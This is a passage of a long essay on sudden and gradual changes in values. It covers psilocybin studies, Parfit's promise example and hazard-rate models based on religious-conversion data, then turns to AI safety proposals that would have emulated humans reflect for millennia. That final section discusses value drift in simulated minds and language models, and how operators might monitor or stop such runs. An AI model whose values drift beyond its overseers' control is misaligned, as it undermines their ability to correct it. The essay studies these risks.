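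Evidence on values themselves is much thinner. Lyons and Carhart-Harris (2018) measured authoritarian political views in seven patients with severe depression, who then took psilocybin twice. A week afterwards, their views were less authoritarian and they felt more connected to nature. They still felt more connected to nature after 7 to 12 months, but by then the difference in their political views could have been due to chance. The comparison group was seven healthy people who did not take the drug, so the study can't separate the drug's effect from the effect of recovering from depression.

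None of these studies counted sudden changes in values, but they show why participants' approval is hard to interpret. Harman imagines a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices and be happy with all of them. People who had taken it might also call the experience one of the most meaningful of their lives. Harman's example shows that high ratings can't rule out that psilocybin works this way, but it isn't evidence that it does.

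The volunteers do well on some of the tests. They chose to take the drug knowing it might affect them deeply, and most were pleased afterwards, so their earlier and later selves both approved. Griffiths and colleagues also asked the volunteers' friends, relatives and coworkers, who reported small positive changes in the volunteers' attitudes and behaviour two months later. This evidence is more independent, because these observers had not taken the drug and so it had not affected the values they judged by.

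### Binding a later self

A person who expects to change, and doesn't trust their later self's approval, can try to limit what that self can do. The young Russian did this with a legal document and his wife's promise.

Parfit says that I can promise to help you and all your later selves, because people can promise to help others. But he finds it plausible that I can bind only my present self, just as I can't make a promise on behalf of somebody else. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses this second claim against the example, arguing that if the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away land that this other self would inherit.

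Beck adds that the wife will also have changed in the twenty years or so that he assumes have passed. If she too has become a new self, her promise no longer binds her, and her marriage vows might not either. If her husband's change amounts to his death, she is his widow and can't give a wife's consent. Beck concludes that nobody who took Parfit's view seriously could sincerely make a long-term promise.

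His most convincing point is that the husband has lost his socialism but not all of his memories, projects and character traits. His wife made her promise to the whole man, so some of that man is still there to release her. If selves differ by degrees, her obligation and her husband's right to release her from it should also be matters of degree, and Parfit doesn't say how to measure either.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives another argument against binding one's later self. He compares our future selves to future generations, who "have no vote" and need someone to protect their interests. His example is a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that he may suffer for it fifty years later. The young Russian is also making a decision at his later self's expense, but he is doing it for the peasants, so whether he may bind himself depends partly on what they are owed.

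The main practical objection to binding is that it puts the less informed self in charge. At 25, the Russian has never run an estate, and he may be wrong about what the peasants need. To justify the document, he has to distrust his later self and also trust his present judgment that whatever he learns in the next twenty years will matter less than what he might lose.

This is easiest to justify when illness or addiction is likely to damage the later person's judgement, as in the smoker's case. People with dementia often have different preferences from those they wrote down while healthy, and the law does not consider them competent to change their instructions. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, if they have changed deeply enough, holding them to those instructions is like holding them to another person's. The entry also describes Jennifer Lackey's argument against prison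 sentences without any chance of parole, which is that such sentences leave no room for evidence of how the prisoner has changed. An irrevocable promise to oneself also leaves no room for evidence of change.

The timing of commitments that are hard to reverse also matters. A recruit who burns his passport, or a convert who gives away her savings in the first week, is protecting values that may be only days old. Catholic religious orders guard against this by requiring a novitiate of at least a year before a person takes vows, so that excitement can fade and the old values can return.

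The Russian could have bound himself less tightly. He could have given away half the land, or asked his wife to consent only if he repeated his request a year later. A delay would stop him if he asked in a passing mood, but not if the change in his values lasted. He could also have told her to consent only for reasons that he would have accepted as a young man. She would then agree if he had found out about the moneylenders, and refuse if he had merely grown fond of being rich. But she would also have to refuse if he had learned something about justice that he could not have understood at 25.

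## How the risk of a sudden change adds up over time

The young Russian was worried about the next twenty years or so. Someone worried about the next thousand would need to know how the chance of a change grows with time. Gradual drift can stay within fixed limits however long it continues, but the risk from rare jumps keeps adding up. Simple models show why, and the Dutch panel study of religious change provides a yearly rate to use in them. The resulting figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of what would happen to a real person.

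### Drift around a set point

Suppose a woman's concern for tradition gets a score, *x*, every year. She also has a *set point*, *m*, a usual level to which she tends to return. A simple model of drift is:

next year's *x* = *x* + *k*(*m* − *x*) + *e*

Here *k* is the share of the gap between her score and her set point that she closes in a year, and *e* is that year's random push, perhaps from a funeral, a new job or an argument. In this example, *k* is 0.2 and the pushes have a standard deviation of 0.6. If one year's push moves her by a full unit, 0.8 of it is left after one year, about 0.33 after five and 0.11 after ten.

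Old pushes fade, so they cannot pile up. Each year the pull shrinks her distance from the set point to 0.8 of what it was. This shrinks the variance, which is the standard deviation squared, to 0.64 of what it was, and the new push adds 0.36. The two effects balance when *V* = 0.64*V* + 0.36, which gives a variance of 1. If the pushes follow a bell curve, she will be within two units of her set point about 95 per cent of the time, whether we look after ten years or ten thousand.

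Without the pull, every push would be permanent. The variance would grow by 0.36 a year, and the standard deviation would be 1.9 after ten years and 19 after a thousand. Even slow drift can therefore be harmful, because it grows without limit unless something pulls the person back, and it may not be possible to tell from a short record whether anything does. If she closed 1 per cent of the gap each year, the standard deviation would be 1.8 after ten years, almost the same as with no pull, but it would never rise above about 4.3.

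### Jumps that move the set point

Now suppose that something moves the set point itself once in a thousand years on average. The moves are equally likely to be up or down, and they have a standard deviation of 5 units. With *k* at 0.2 again, the woman follows the same rule as before and covers half the distance to her new set point in about three years and nine-tenths in about ten. That is slow for a conversion, but short compared with the centuries before and after it.

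Nothing in the model pulls the set point back, so each jump is permanent and later jumps add to it. The table gives the standard deviation of her distance from her starting point.

| Years | Drift only | Drift and jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 15.8 |

After 60 years, about 94 per cent of people in this model have had no jump and look exactly like people who only drift, while the rest may have moved a long way. The figure of 1.5 therefore does not mean that everybody has moved a little further.

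That percentage comes from the *hazard rate*, λ, which is the chance per year that an event happens to someone to whom it has not yet happened. The chance of getting through one year without a jump is 1 − λ. To get through *t* years, a person has to do this *t* times in a row, and for small yearly risks the chance of that is very close to exp(−λ*t*). The chance of at least one jump is therefore:

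1 − exp(−λ*t*)

With λ at 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one jump is 4 per cent over 40 years and 63 per cent over 1,000. An observer who followed the woman for 40 years would probably see no jump, find that the drift model fitted her scores well, and predict that she would still be within two units of her starting set point a thousand years later. More often than not, a jump would have moved her set point by then. More precise measurements during the 40 years would not help, because there would be no jump in the record to detect.

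Real values can't move without limit, since a questionnaire scale has two ends and Rokeach's 36 values can be ranked in only so many ways. But in a model with jumps, a person's original values gradually stop predicting their present ones. This assumes that set points stay where a jump leaves them. If temperament or upbringing pulled them back over several decades, the total change from jumps would be bounded too. Most people who joined the Unification Church in Barker's study left within two years, and they may never have had a new set point.

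### A yearly rate from the Dutch panel

Of the roughly 20,000 people Bleidorn and colleagues followed, 181 converted and 450 deconverted, a total of 631 changes. If every participant had answered all eleven yearly waves, the researchers would have followed each person for ten years, or about 200,000 person-years in total. Dividing 631 by 200,000 gives a hazard rate of about 0.3 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one change is 17 per cent over 60 years and 96 per cent over 1,000.

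Neither percentage measures the risk of a sudden change in values. The figure of 200,000 person-years is a rough upper estimate, because panel members join late, skip years and drop out. Most of the changes were also small, at least in the traits, well-being and religious habits the study measured.

The first problem makes the rate too low. *Secularization Trends Obscure Developmental Changes in Religiosity* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of answers in each wave of what appears to be the same panel. Of the 14,348 participants, only between 5,574 and 7,401 answered the question about belief in God in any one wave, for a total of about 66,800 answers. If the conversion study had similar coverage, the rate was nearer 0.9 per cent a year, and the chance of a change over 60 years was 43 per cent. That would not be surprising, since *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their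 Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025) reports that 35 per cent of adults in the United States have left the religion of their youth, though this includes people who left as children.

The second problem makes the risk of a value jump look far too high. Among Americans who had left their childhood religion, 38 per cent told Alper and colleagues that an important reason was that they "just gradually drifted away", and the same share said the religion had not been important in their life. Many of these people probably changed their religious label long after their values had settled.

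If one in twenty of the 631 recorded changes is a value jump, or about 32 of them, the lower rate of 0.3 per cent gives a hazard rate for value jumps of about 0.016 per cent a year. The chance of at least one value jump then rises from 0.9 per cent over 60 years to 15 per cent over 1,000 years and 79 per cent over 10,000.

Nobody has measured the share that we set at one in twenty, and the result depends heavily on it. If the share is one in a hundred, the risk is 3 per cent over 1,000 years and 27 per cent over 10,000. If it is one in five, the risk is 47 per cent over 1,000 years and close to certain over 10,000. If we keep one in twenty but use the higher rate of 0.9 per cent, the risk is 38 per cent over 1,000 years and 99 per cent over 10,000. The count also leaves out value jumps unrelated to joining or leaving Christianity, such as those that politics, parenthood or emigration may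 cause.

### Age and changing times

All these calculations assume a constant hazard rate, but survey data suggest that the rate changes with age. Of the Americans who had changed religion in Alper and colleagues' survey, 85 per cent had done so by the age of 30, and 46 per cent as children or teenagers. Some of this pattern would arise because young respondents have not had time to change late in life. But respondents aged 65 and over were also far more likely to have changed before 30 than after.

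People tend to leave religion earlier than they join it. Of those who grew up in a religion and now have none, 53 per cent left before they were 18 and another 36 per cent before 30. Among people who switched religions, or took one up after growing up without any, about three in ten did so before 18.

In the projections of Pew Research Center's *Modeling the Future of Religion in America*, 31 per cent of people raised as Christians become unaffiliated between the ages of 15 and 29, which corresponds to a hazard rate of roughly 2.5 per cent a year. In some older generations, a further 7 per cent of those raised as Christians leave between 30 and 65. If 70 per cent were still Christian at 30, this is roughly 0.3 per cent a year, about an eighth of the earlier rate.

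The rate at which people change religion after 30 hardly affects Pew Research Center's projections. When Pew assumed that nobody would change religion after that age, the projected Christian share of the American population in 2070 was 47 per cent instead of 46. In a life of a thousand years, the rate after 30 matters most, because 97 per cent of the life comes after that age.

The later rate may have little to do with age. Pew Research Center suspects that older Christians left because Americans of all ages were becoming less religious at the time, and its projections include no such late departures for people born after 1990. Other American figures also suggest that the period matters. Among adults who were raised in a religion, 74 per cent of those aged 65 and over still identify with it, but only 55 per cent of those under 30 do. If the rate were constant, the older group should have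 lost more people, because its members have had several more decades to leave. Counting from the age of 15, the older group's losses imply an average rate of at most 0.6 per cent a year, and the younger group's imply at least 4 per cent.

Among Americans raised without a religion, the age difference is reversed. Of those aged 65 and over, 46 per cent now have a religion, compared with 20 per cent of those under 30. Alper and colleagues point out that the older group has had more time to change. Older people also grew up when religion was more common, so the two patterns together fit a national decline in religion better than any fixed effect of age.

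In a study of secularization in the Netherlands, Bleidorn and colleagues tried to separate the effect of growing older from changes across Dutch society. After allowing for the general trend, they found no decline in religiosity among young adults, and found that it rose over the rest of adulthood, most steeply between about 55 and 80. On a scale from 0 to 5, belief in God rose by 0.013 with each year of age but fell by 0.060 with each wave of the survey. Year for year, the decline across society was therefore more than four times as large as the apparent rise with age.

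Some of that rise with age may be a difference between generations, because the statistical model has terms for age and survey wave but none for year of birth. An 80-year-old participant grew up in a much more religious country than a 20-year-old did. The scores are also averages, so they do not show how often individuals change suddenly.

The hazard rate also varies with events in a person's life. *Zich bekeren en wisselen van kerkgenootschap in Nederland*, a Dutch study of conversion and moves between churches, found that a spouse's denomination mattered more than any other factor. People in religiously mixed marriages switched significantly more often than others, almost always to their spouse's denomination. The study also found that conversions became rarer over time and departures more common.

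If much of the risk comes with events such as marriage, the number of years a person lives may be a poor measure of exposure. Over 900 years, someone who stayed in one marriage would face this risk once, while someone who remarried every fifty years would face it many times. The rate we measure in ordinary lives is an average over the events in those lives, and nobody knows what mix of events a much longer life would contain.

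### People who differ in how prone they are

The observed rate can fall with time even if nobody's own rate does. Suppose that one person in ten has a hazard rate of 3 per cent a year and the other nine have a rate of 0.02 per cent, which gives an average of about 0.3 per cent. After a hundred years, 95 per cent of the people with the higher rate have changed, and 2 per cent of the others. The average rate among people who have not yet changed is then under 0.04 per cent a year, although each of them is as likely to change as at the start. Overall, 11 per cent of people have changed, compared with 27 per cent if everyone had shared the average rate. The decline after 30 in Starbuck's figures may partly reflect differences of this kind.

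Statisticians often describe such differences with a gamma distribution, a family of curves that can represent anything from near equality to a few very prone people among many resistant ones. Each person's hazard rate is λ multiplied by a personal factor. The factors average 1 and have a variance *v*. The chance that a randomly chosen person changes at least once in *t* years is then:

1 − (1 + *v*λ*t*)^(−1/*v*)

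With a variance of 4, people's rates differ greatly. Half of all people have less than a fifth of the average rate, and one in ten has about three times the average or more. With this variance and the Dutch rate of 0.3 per cent, the formula gives a chance of a change over 1,000 years of about 48 per cent, instead of 96 per cent. The table shows the same comparison for other periods, and for value jumps, assuming that one change in twenty is a value jump. All the entries are illustrations.

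| Chance of at least one event | 60 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded change, same rate for everyone | 17% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| Any recorded change, people differ strongly | 13% | 48% | 70% |
| Value jump, same rate for everyone | 0.9% | 15% | 79% |
| Value jump, people differ strongly | 0.9% | 12% | 39% |

The two assumptions give similar answers over 60 years (almost identical for value jumps) but very different answers over thousands of years. The variance of 4 is only an example, since the Dutch counts do not show how much people differ. To estimate that, researchers would need to see whether the same people keep changing while others never do.

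If people do differ this much, choosing someone who has already been stable for a long time reduces the risk, but only modestly. In this model, a person chosen at random has a 48 per cent chance of changing within 1,000 years, and someone who has already gone 60 years without a change has a 41 per cent chance of changing in the next 1,000. Choosing people who have been stable for 60 years excludes most of those who are most prone to change, but it doesn't separate a person whose rate is 0.1 per cent from one whose rate is 0.01 per cent, because both will usually get through 60 years unchanged.

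A fall in the observed rate could also mean that people really do become more settled. How much this helps depends on how the fall continues. Start again from the Dutch rate of 0.3 per cent and consider two ways in which everyone's rate might decline:

- It halves every fifty years. The yearly risks then add up to a finite total, and the chance of ever changing is only 20 per cent, however long the person lives.
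- It falls in inverse proportion to age, starting at 60, so that it has halved by 120 and halved again by 240. The risk never stops growing, though it grows more and more slowly. It is 42 per cent after 1,000 years and 62 per cent after 10,000.

After the first fifty years, the annual hazard rate is about 0.16 per cent if it halves every fifty years and 0.17 per cent if it falls in inverse proportion to age. If each person's rate stays constant but rates differ widely between people, the average among those who have not yet changed is 0.19 per cent. Even a large study would have trouble telling these three cases apart, yet over 10,000 years they lead to risks of 20, 62 and 70 per cent. Evidence that people change less often as they grow older is therefore not enough to show that a very long life would be safe. We would also need to know how the rate declines far beyond any age anyone has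 reached.

### Changes that reverse

To predict what someone will value at a particular time, we need to estimate how likely they are to be in the changed state then. The chance of at least one change also includes cases where the change didn't last, such as a person who left a church, came back after ten years and stayed for the next nine hundred.

Suppose that people leave their original state at a rate λ and return to it at a rate μ. The chance of being away from it after *t* years is:

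λ/(λ + μ) × (1 − exp(−(λ + μ)*t*))

As *t* grows, the last factor approaches 1, and the chance settles at λ/(λ + μ). This is also the share of a very long life that the person spends in the changed state.

The Dutch data give rough values for both rates. At the first wave, 42 per cent of the participants in Bleidorn and colleagues' study of secularization belonged to a Christian church. If we divide the 200,000 person-years in that proportion, Christians account for 84,000 and everyone else for 116,000. The 450 deconverts then imply that 0.54 per cent of Christians left each year, and the 181 converts that 0.16 per cent of everyone else joined. At these rates, a Christian would have a 26 per cent chance of being outside the church after 60 years and a 77 per cent chance after 1,000. The chance of having left at least once in the 1,000 years would be more than 99 per cent. On average, each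 period inside the church would last about 190 years and each period outside it about 640.

The 77 per cent figure assumes that former Christians return as readily as other people convert. Hysteresis is a reason to doubt this, since a switch may be harder to undo than to make. The 77 per cent does not depend on the doubtful figure of 200,000 person-years. If the true number were a third as large, both rates would be three times as high, and the person would reach the same share sooner.

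Reversals therefore limit the risk without protecting the starting values. After a thousand years, someone who began outside the church would also have a 77 per cent chance of being outside it, so the starting point makes almost no difference. Assuming only two states also makes the risk look smaller, because a person who leaves a religion may later take up a third outlook instead of going back. If there were ten outlooks and people moved between all of them at equal rates, a person would eventually spend only a tenth of the time in the original one.

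Pew Research Center describes the same kind of balance in whole populations. In 2019, 23 per cent of American adults raised as Christians had become unaffiliated, and 27 per cent of those raised without a religion had become Christian. Despite these similar rates, about 50 million people had left Christianity and fewer than 8 million had joined, because far more had been raised as Christians. As the groups become closer in size, so do the flows between them, and each group's share can stabilise. At the rates Pew uses for young adults, 31 per cent leaving and 21 per cent joining, the flows would balance when Christians made up about 40 per cent of the two groups, ignoring births, migration and other religions.

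David Voas, a social scientist at University College London, thinks no such balance will come. He regards secularization as a permanent change that each society goes through once, and says that "once out, the toothpaste will not go back in the tube". If he is right, the return rate in the formula is close to zero, and the share of people away from religion keeps rising towards 100 per cent. His claim is about societies, so some individuals may still return, but a return rate measured in one period may not hold in later ones.

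### What a short study can rule out

Suppose researchers followed a thousand people for ten years, looked carefully for value jumps and found none. If the hazard rate is λ per year, the chance of seeing no jump in these 10,000 person-years is exp(−10,000λ), which falls to 5 per cent when λ is 0.03 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the study would rule out annual rates above 0.03 per cent, but not lower ones.

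At a rate of 0.03 per cent a year, the risk of a jump is under 2 per cent over 60 years, but 26 per cent over 1,000 years and 95 per cent over 10,000. The study would therefore reassure anyone planning an ordinary life, but we could learn very little from it about a life of millennia.

When a study finds no jumps, the upper limit on the yearly rate is about three divided by the number of person-years observed. To be confident that the risk over 1,000 years is at most 1 per cent, researchers would need to find no jumps in about 300,000 person-years, for example in 30,000 people followed for ten years each. A single person's record is almost useless for this, because 40 years without a jump are compatible with any rate up to about 7.5 per cent a year. At that highest rate, a jump in the next 40 years would be very likely.

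These limits assume that the researchers would notice every jump. If their questionnaires detected only half, the limit from 10,000 person-years would double to 0.06 per cent a year, and the risk over 1,000 years could be as high as 45 per cent. Both figures would be higher still if some converts had dropped out of the study.

Adding up person-years also treats ten thousand people followed for one year as equivalent to ten people followed for a thousand. They are equivalent only if the rate stays the same throughout life. In rich countries, roughly one ten-year-old in 10,000 dies each year. Someone who studied only ten-year-olds and assumed a constant rate would conclude that people live for 10,000 years on average. A larger sample would not correct this, because it would still contain no information about old age. The hazard rate for value jumps might likewise rise or fall at ages that nobody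 has yet reached.

People in the same study also live through the same history. Following a thousand people through one calm decade provides a lot of evidence about that decade but very little about revolutions, wars or religious revivals, in which many people may change at once. Conditions can shift quickly. In 2015, Pew Research Center projected the religious make-up of the United States, assuming that people would keep changing religion at a steady rate. People then began leaving their religions faster, and by 2020 the country already looked much as Pew had projected for 2050.

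The later projections include scenarios in which people leave Christianity at an increasing rate, but none in which it grows again. Pew Research Center says it has no recent data from which to model a revival, but does not rule one out.

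## Long subjective lives: brain emulations and imitations of humans

Some proposals for making powerful AI safe would act on the conclusions a person would reach after as much as ten thousand subjective years of thinking. They would obtain these conclusions by running a copy of the person on a computer or by predicting what the person would conclude. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objects that this practically invites the person's values to change. Writers have debated the problem mostly in forum posts and comments, using arguments and thought experiments.

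### Reasons to let a mind think for so long

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a well-known proposal of this kind by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this proposal, an extremely advanced AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it did and consider all the arguments, understood themselves perfectly, and had more self-control or more power to change themselves. The AI would act on these wishes only to the extent that most of these improved people would predictably agree.

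The first condition is the least controversial. A donor who chose a charity that wastes its money would still get the help for the poor that she wanted. Giving the donor the power to change herself is riskier, because she might alter her motives and stop caring about the poor.

Supporters of long reflection accept this risk because they think people's present values may be badly mistaken. Forethought argues that if AI systems locked in something close to current human values, the world would probably miss out on almost all of its potential value. The argument is about AI systems that revise their values through careful philosophy, but it would apply to emulated people too. If the argument is right, a mind that thought for ten thousand years and kept exactly the values it started with would also have failed.

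Other proposals use copies of people to do research quickly. In the discussion of Armstrong's objection, a commenter imagines a team that needs five years to work out how to make its AI safe but is only one week ahead of rivals who are building an unsafe one. The team's AI could simulate the researchers doing five years of work and hand over the results within the week. The copies would have to think roughly 260 times as fast as living people.

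Early emulations might be much too slow to fit a long subjective life into a short calendar time. A rough estimate from 2026 is that they would run at most about five times as fast as a living brain and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour each. Ten thousand subjective years would then take two thousand calendar years and cost between $350 billion and $1.4 trillion. Ten copies that each worked for a subjective week would finish in about a day and a half and cost between $7 million and $27 million altogether. Computing may become far cheaper, and an AI might predict a person's conclusions without running a full emulation. But the first emulations would need many calendar years to live a long subjective life, so people outside would have plenty of time to notice a change in their values.

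### Solving a problem or changing one's values

Armstrong says people sometimes answer his objection by arguing that any attempt to design a safe AI involves a lot of thinking, so it can't be wrong to leave that thinking to a copy. He replies that "more thinking" can mean solving particular problems or changing one's own values. He considers it fairly safe to give ten copies of himself ten theorems to prove or disprove, with a subjective week each. But he does not trust an instruction to do whatever a copy of him would do after thinking about morality for ten thousand years. It isn't even clear what "a copy of him" or "thinking" would mean over such a period.

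For cases in between, he suggests judging by how long the copy thinks, what kind of problem it works on, and how much information it can send back. The last matters because someone who does not trust a proof's author can still check the proof. If a mathematician became a religious fanatic during the week, her proof would be just as valid. A long plan for governing the world gives a changed mind many more chances to act on its new values, and nobody can check the plan without some view of what is good.

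The kind of problem someone works on and the length of time they spend on it are separate sources of risk. Someone who spent ten thousand years proving theorems would have as much time to lose their faith or fall out with their colleagues as someone who spent ten thousand years on ethics. The ten copies would live through about ten weeks in total, so if the yearly risk is constant, they would be exposed to roughly a fifty-thousandth as much of it.

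Some problems can't be solved without risking a change in values. A commenter on Armstrong's post worries less about a copy that has spent ten thousand years thinking about one problem than about one that has simply lived that long. The commenter makes an exception for questions about the nature of morality, where some change would probably be welcome. The proposals therefore face a difficulty, since copies are safer if they are restricted to proving theorems, but the people who proposed ten thousand years of reflection wanted answers to moral questions.

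### Ten years in a locked house

Armstrong also compares the proposals to locking AI safety researchers in an isolated house without internet for ten years and seeing what they come up with. People would immediately see the flaws in this plan and reject it, but he thinks they are more willing to accept it when it involves a simulation, because that feels remote and abstract. Research today has many approaches and institutions, and researchers get feedback from colleagues and the world around them, which keeps their morality connected to the wider culture. Most of the simulation proposals remove this variety and feedback.

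He expects a simulation to be considerably stranger than a house. Its operators could alter the researchers' moods or how tired they felt, and he isn't sure how he would react to knowing that. He does not think such projects are impossible, but says they would need thorough planning with many psychologists and some anthropologists.

Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, replied that the copy could spend its first few years working out how to protect itself against changes in its values. He thought designing a group was more urgent, because a person thinking alone for even a few years would probably go mad. Armstrong answered that he had already found problems in these proposals that other people had not expected. He thinks such a simulation would have failed if one of those people had gone into it, and he barely trusts himself to do better. According to another comment, a person who relied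 only on the resources inside the simulation would fail to protect their values, though a group might succeed.

Spending the first years building safeguards makes sense if the main danger is gradual drift, since a person's values usually change little in a few years. It protects much less against a sudden change in values, which could come before the safeguards were ready. The copy would then design them to protect its new values. Whoever runs the simulation could reduce this danger by keeping control of the safeguards, or by stopping each run before it got very long.

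A group also has to start with the right rules. Wei Dai lists some of the choices: whom to include, how members may interact, how to settle on an answer if they disagree, and when they may change the rules. If the designers choose badly, relations within the group could break down before its members could repair them. The commenter who imagined the research team proposed a simulated copy of a pleasant town, with at least 30 people and ideally a few hundred, including friends and family. The commenter would still run it for only a few years, and thinks any simulation that lasts long compared with a human life is dangerous.

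Wei Dai's third reply is that ordinary life will soon change people's values too. He expects the real world to become so strange that it might not be hard to build a safer virtual environment. Another commenter suggested that living humans should do the ten thousand years of thinking themselves, passing the task from one generation to the next. Values could still change, as the fall in religious belief within a few decades shows, and humanity would have to avoid catastrophe the whole time.

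The comparison with ordinary life is fair, so the risk of value change in a simulation is not enough reason to reject the simulation. But people in a society change at different times and in different directions, and they can argue with each other. If everyone has agreed in advance to follow one copy's conclusions, a single sudden change in that copy's values could decide the outcome.

### Seven steps that each seem right

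In the post *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death*, Armstrong describes how he might end up with terrible values by becoming, at each step, the person he wanted to be. CEV is short for Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition. Each version of him chooses the values of the next:

1. Armstrong 1 wants to care more about other people.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and begins to care more about animals.
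3. Armstrong 3 wonders why humans should count for more than animals, and extends his concern equally to all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 finds the boundary of sentience arbitrary, so he includes all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 can't draw a clear line around life either, because of cases such as viruses. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. Armstrong 6 thinks that there may be art and beauty in everything, so he makes himself value everything.
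7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

Armstrong claims only that this could happen, not that it would. He also gives the final values no credit for having grown out of his own, since he could probably be made to accept any values at all under torture. An imagined opponent objects that, unlike in the torture case, Armstrong would have followed a path he wanted to follow. Armstrong answers that now he knows where the path leads, he must change it, even if that means giving up something that sounds good, such as growing, learning or becoming more altruistic. When his initial values conflict sharply with later ones, he wants the initial values to prevail.

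Several commenters on *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death* thought a more intelligent version of Armstrong would notice mistakes in the steps. For example, a blurred boundary between living and non-living things does not make everything equally alive, and "value everything worthwhile" is circular. These criticisms are sound, but Armstrong called the example "purely illustrative", and correcting its errors would not rule out another sequence in which every step was more convincing.

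A more serious objection is that the first person in the sequence may be the mistaken one. A commenter imagines a white man in the eighteenth century who opposes rights for black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. He correctly sees where the argument leads but is wrong to treat this as a reason to reject it. Armstrong's rule would let the man's initial values prevail, so it would prevent moral learning as well as madness.

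It is hard to find a rule that blocks the bad sequence and allows the good one. Another commenter imagines a person showing the seven steps to a young AI as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. The person isn't clever enough to say, so he asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI agrees, and asks for a general rule for deciding which improvements are safe.

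One suggested rule is to simulate an argument between the first and last versions of a mind, and accept the final values only if the first version is persuaded. Nobody can do this for living people, because the earlier self no longer exists when the later one does. Parfit's young Russian could only leave instructions with his wife. If she had had a saved copy of him at 25, she could have run it and let it hear what the older man had learned about the peasants.

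Other commenters asked how the AI would distinguish persuasion from hypnosis, brainwashing or clever manipulation. Armstrong 7 might consider hypnosis an ethical way to communicate with a less intelligent person. Restricting the two versions to written statements with probabilities attached might prevent some manipulation, but a commenter doubted that this would persuade many racists to give up racism. The restriction would also unfairly favor whichever version argued better, which after ten thousand years would almost certainly be the later one.

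Another commenter suggested letting a person's values move only two or three steps from their starting point, unless the person's later self approved of going further. This would slow the change and allow time to inspect it. But each of Armstrong's later selves would probably approve of extending the limit, so it would delay the seventh step, not prevent it.

A less drastic method is *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts both their general principles and their particular desires until the two are consistent. In Yudkowsky's proposal, as one commenter understands it, only the desires change. Suppose a man's principle of equal concern conflicts with his special love for his daughter. Yudkowsky's proposal would make him love her less, but reflective equilibrium would let him weaken the principle instead. The commenter therefore thinks people would change less under reflective equilibrium,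 though different people might still end up with the same few sets of values.

The seven steps could count as a value jump or as gradual change, depending on whether they are measured in calendar time or in Armstrong's subjective time. If each step took a subjective year, he would change gradually and deliberately over seven years. If he ran at a hundred times the speed of a living brain, those years would pass in under four weeks. An operator who checked on him once a month could find Armstrong 1 at one check and Armstrong 7 at the next. Checks on a fast mind therefore have to be scheduled by its subjective time, or even slow change will look sudden.

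### What might set off a sudden change

People often join a new faith or a violent group under pressure from friends or relatives who already belong. A person living alone in a simulation would not face that pressure, but he would also have no family or colleagues to question a strange idea. Some of the sudden changes William James described seemed to take place within one mind, and isolation might make that kind of change harder to resist.

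A sealed group would meet two of Lofland and Stark's conditions for conversion, because its members would have intensive contact with one another and no competing attachments outside. If one member adopted a new outlook, the others would also have a close bond with a believer. The underground cells della Porta studied show how isolation can turn commitment to a cause into commitment to comrades. A research group may be gentler, but after a few centuries its members could care more about protecting one another than about the people who sent them.

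A comment on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* raises another worry about isolation. It suggests that modern habits of careful reasoning spread partly because societies had to compete, and that without this pressure a society's reasoning may regress or drift at random. This is a large claim about history, and outside pressure does not always help, since the cells Della Porta studied had powerful enemies and became more extreme. Still, a group with no rivals could adopt poor standards of argument without ever seeing them fail, and then change its values for reasons its founders would have found absurd.

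A well-designed simulation could remove many of the crises that unsettle people, such as illness, poverty and war, but it would probably add others. A woman who woke up as a copy would remember her husband and children, but the original woman would still be living with them. She might find out that her operators could edit her feelings or delete her. If significance quest theory is right, being one copy among thousands could make her feel that she didn't matter, and she might look for a cause that made her feel that she did.

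Becoming an emulation would also clearly be a transformative experience in L. A. Paul's sense. The first person to do it could not ask anyone what it was like, and might want very different things afterwards. The risk of a sudden change in values could therefore be highest in the first few days, when most people would expect the copy to be closest to the original. A short trial would at least reveal a change that early.

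The work itself might matter as much as the surroundings. Someone who thought about ethics every day for centuries would be highly involved in it, and their beliefs might come to support each other strongly. A commenter on Armstrong's original post worried more about values hardening than about them drifting. Some people form their values when young and later turn them into a rigid system that has lost touch with reality. If the cusp model applies here, hardened values could still change suddenly, because high involvement delays a change but also makes it larger.

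An imperfect emulation could also change for reasons unrelated to its experiences. To learn, it would have to copy the rules by which a brain strengthens and weakens the connections between its cells over hours and days. Scientists understand these rules much less well than how cells signal from moment to moment. Small errors in them might act like a drug taken every day, gradually altering the person's mood, learning and personality. The effect might be barely noticeable after ten subjective weeks, but after ten thousand subjective years it could have changed the person more than any argument they encountered.

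The operators could avoid this by fixing all the connections, so that the emulation could think but could not form lasting memories. Its values would then be fairly safe, but it could not spend even a day building on its earlier thoughts unless it wrote them down. Many language models are already similar. Their connections stay fixed during use, and in a long task they rely on a written record of what has happened. If such a system began to express new values during a long run, deleting the record might restore the old ones. Tests of these systems would therefore be weak evidence about an imitated human who learned as people do. They could still show whether a long conversation with other copies is enough to change the values a system expresses.

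Some advocates of emulation expect the copy's values to change, and hope only that it will always care at least a little about the person it came from. Many people feel protective of who they were ten or fifteen years ago, even if they disagree with that younger self about a great deal. In an emulation, this feeling might survive changes that the original would dislike. But people have no experience of looking back on a self from several centuries ago. A sudden change in values could also end the copy's concern for the original, since converts often condemn their former lives.

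### Whether copies would change together

One way to guard against a change in a single copy is to run many copies. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests starting them with slight random differences and letting them think for periods ranging from a week to ten thousand years. The person who commissioned the work would learn how closely the answers agreed before reading any of them. Strong agreement would make the commenter less worried about the result.

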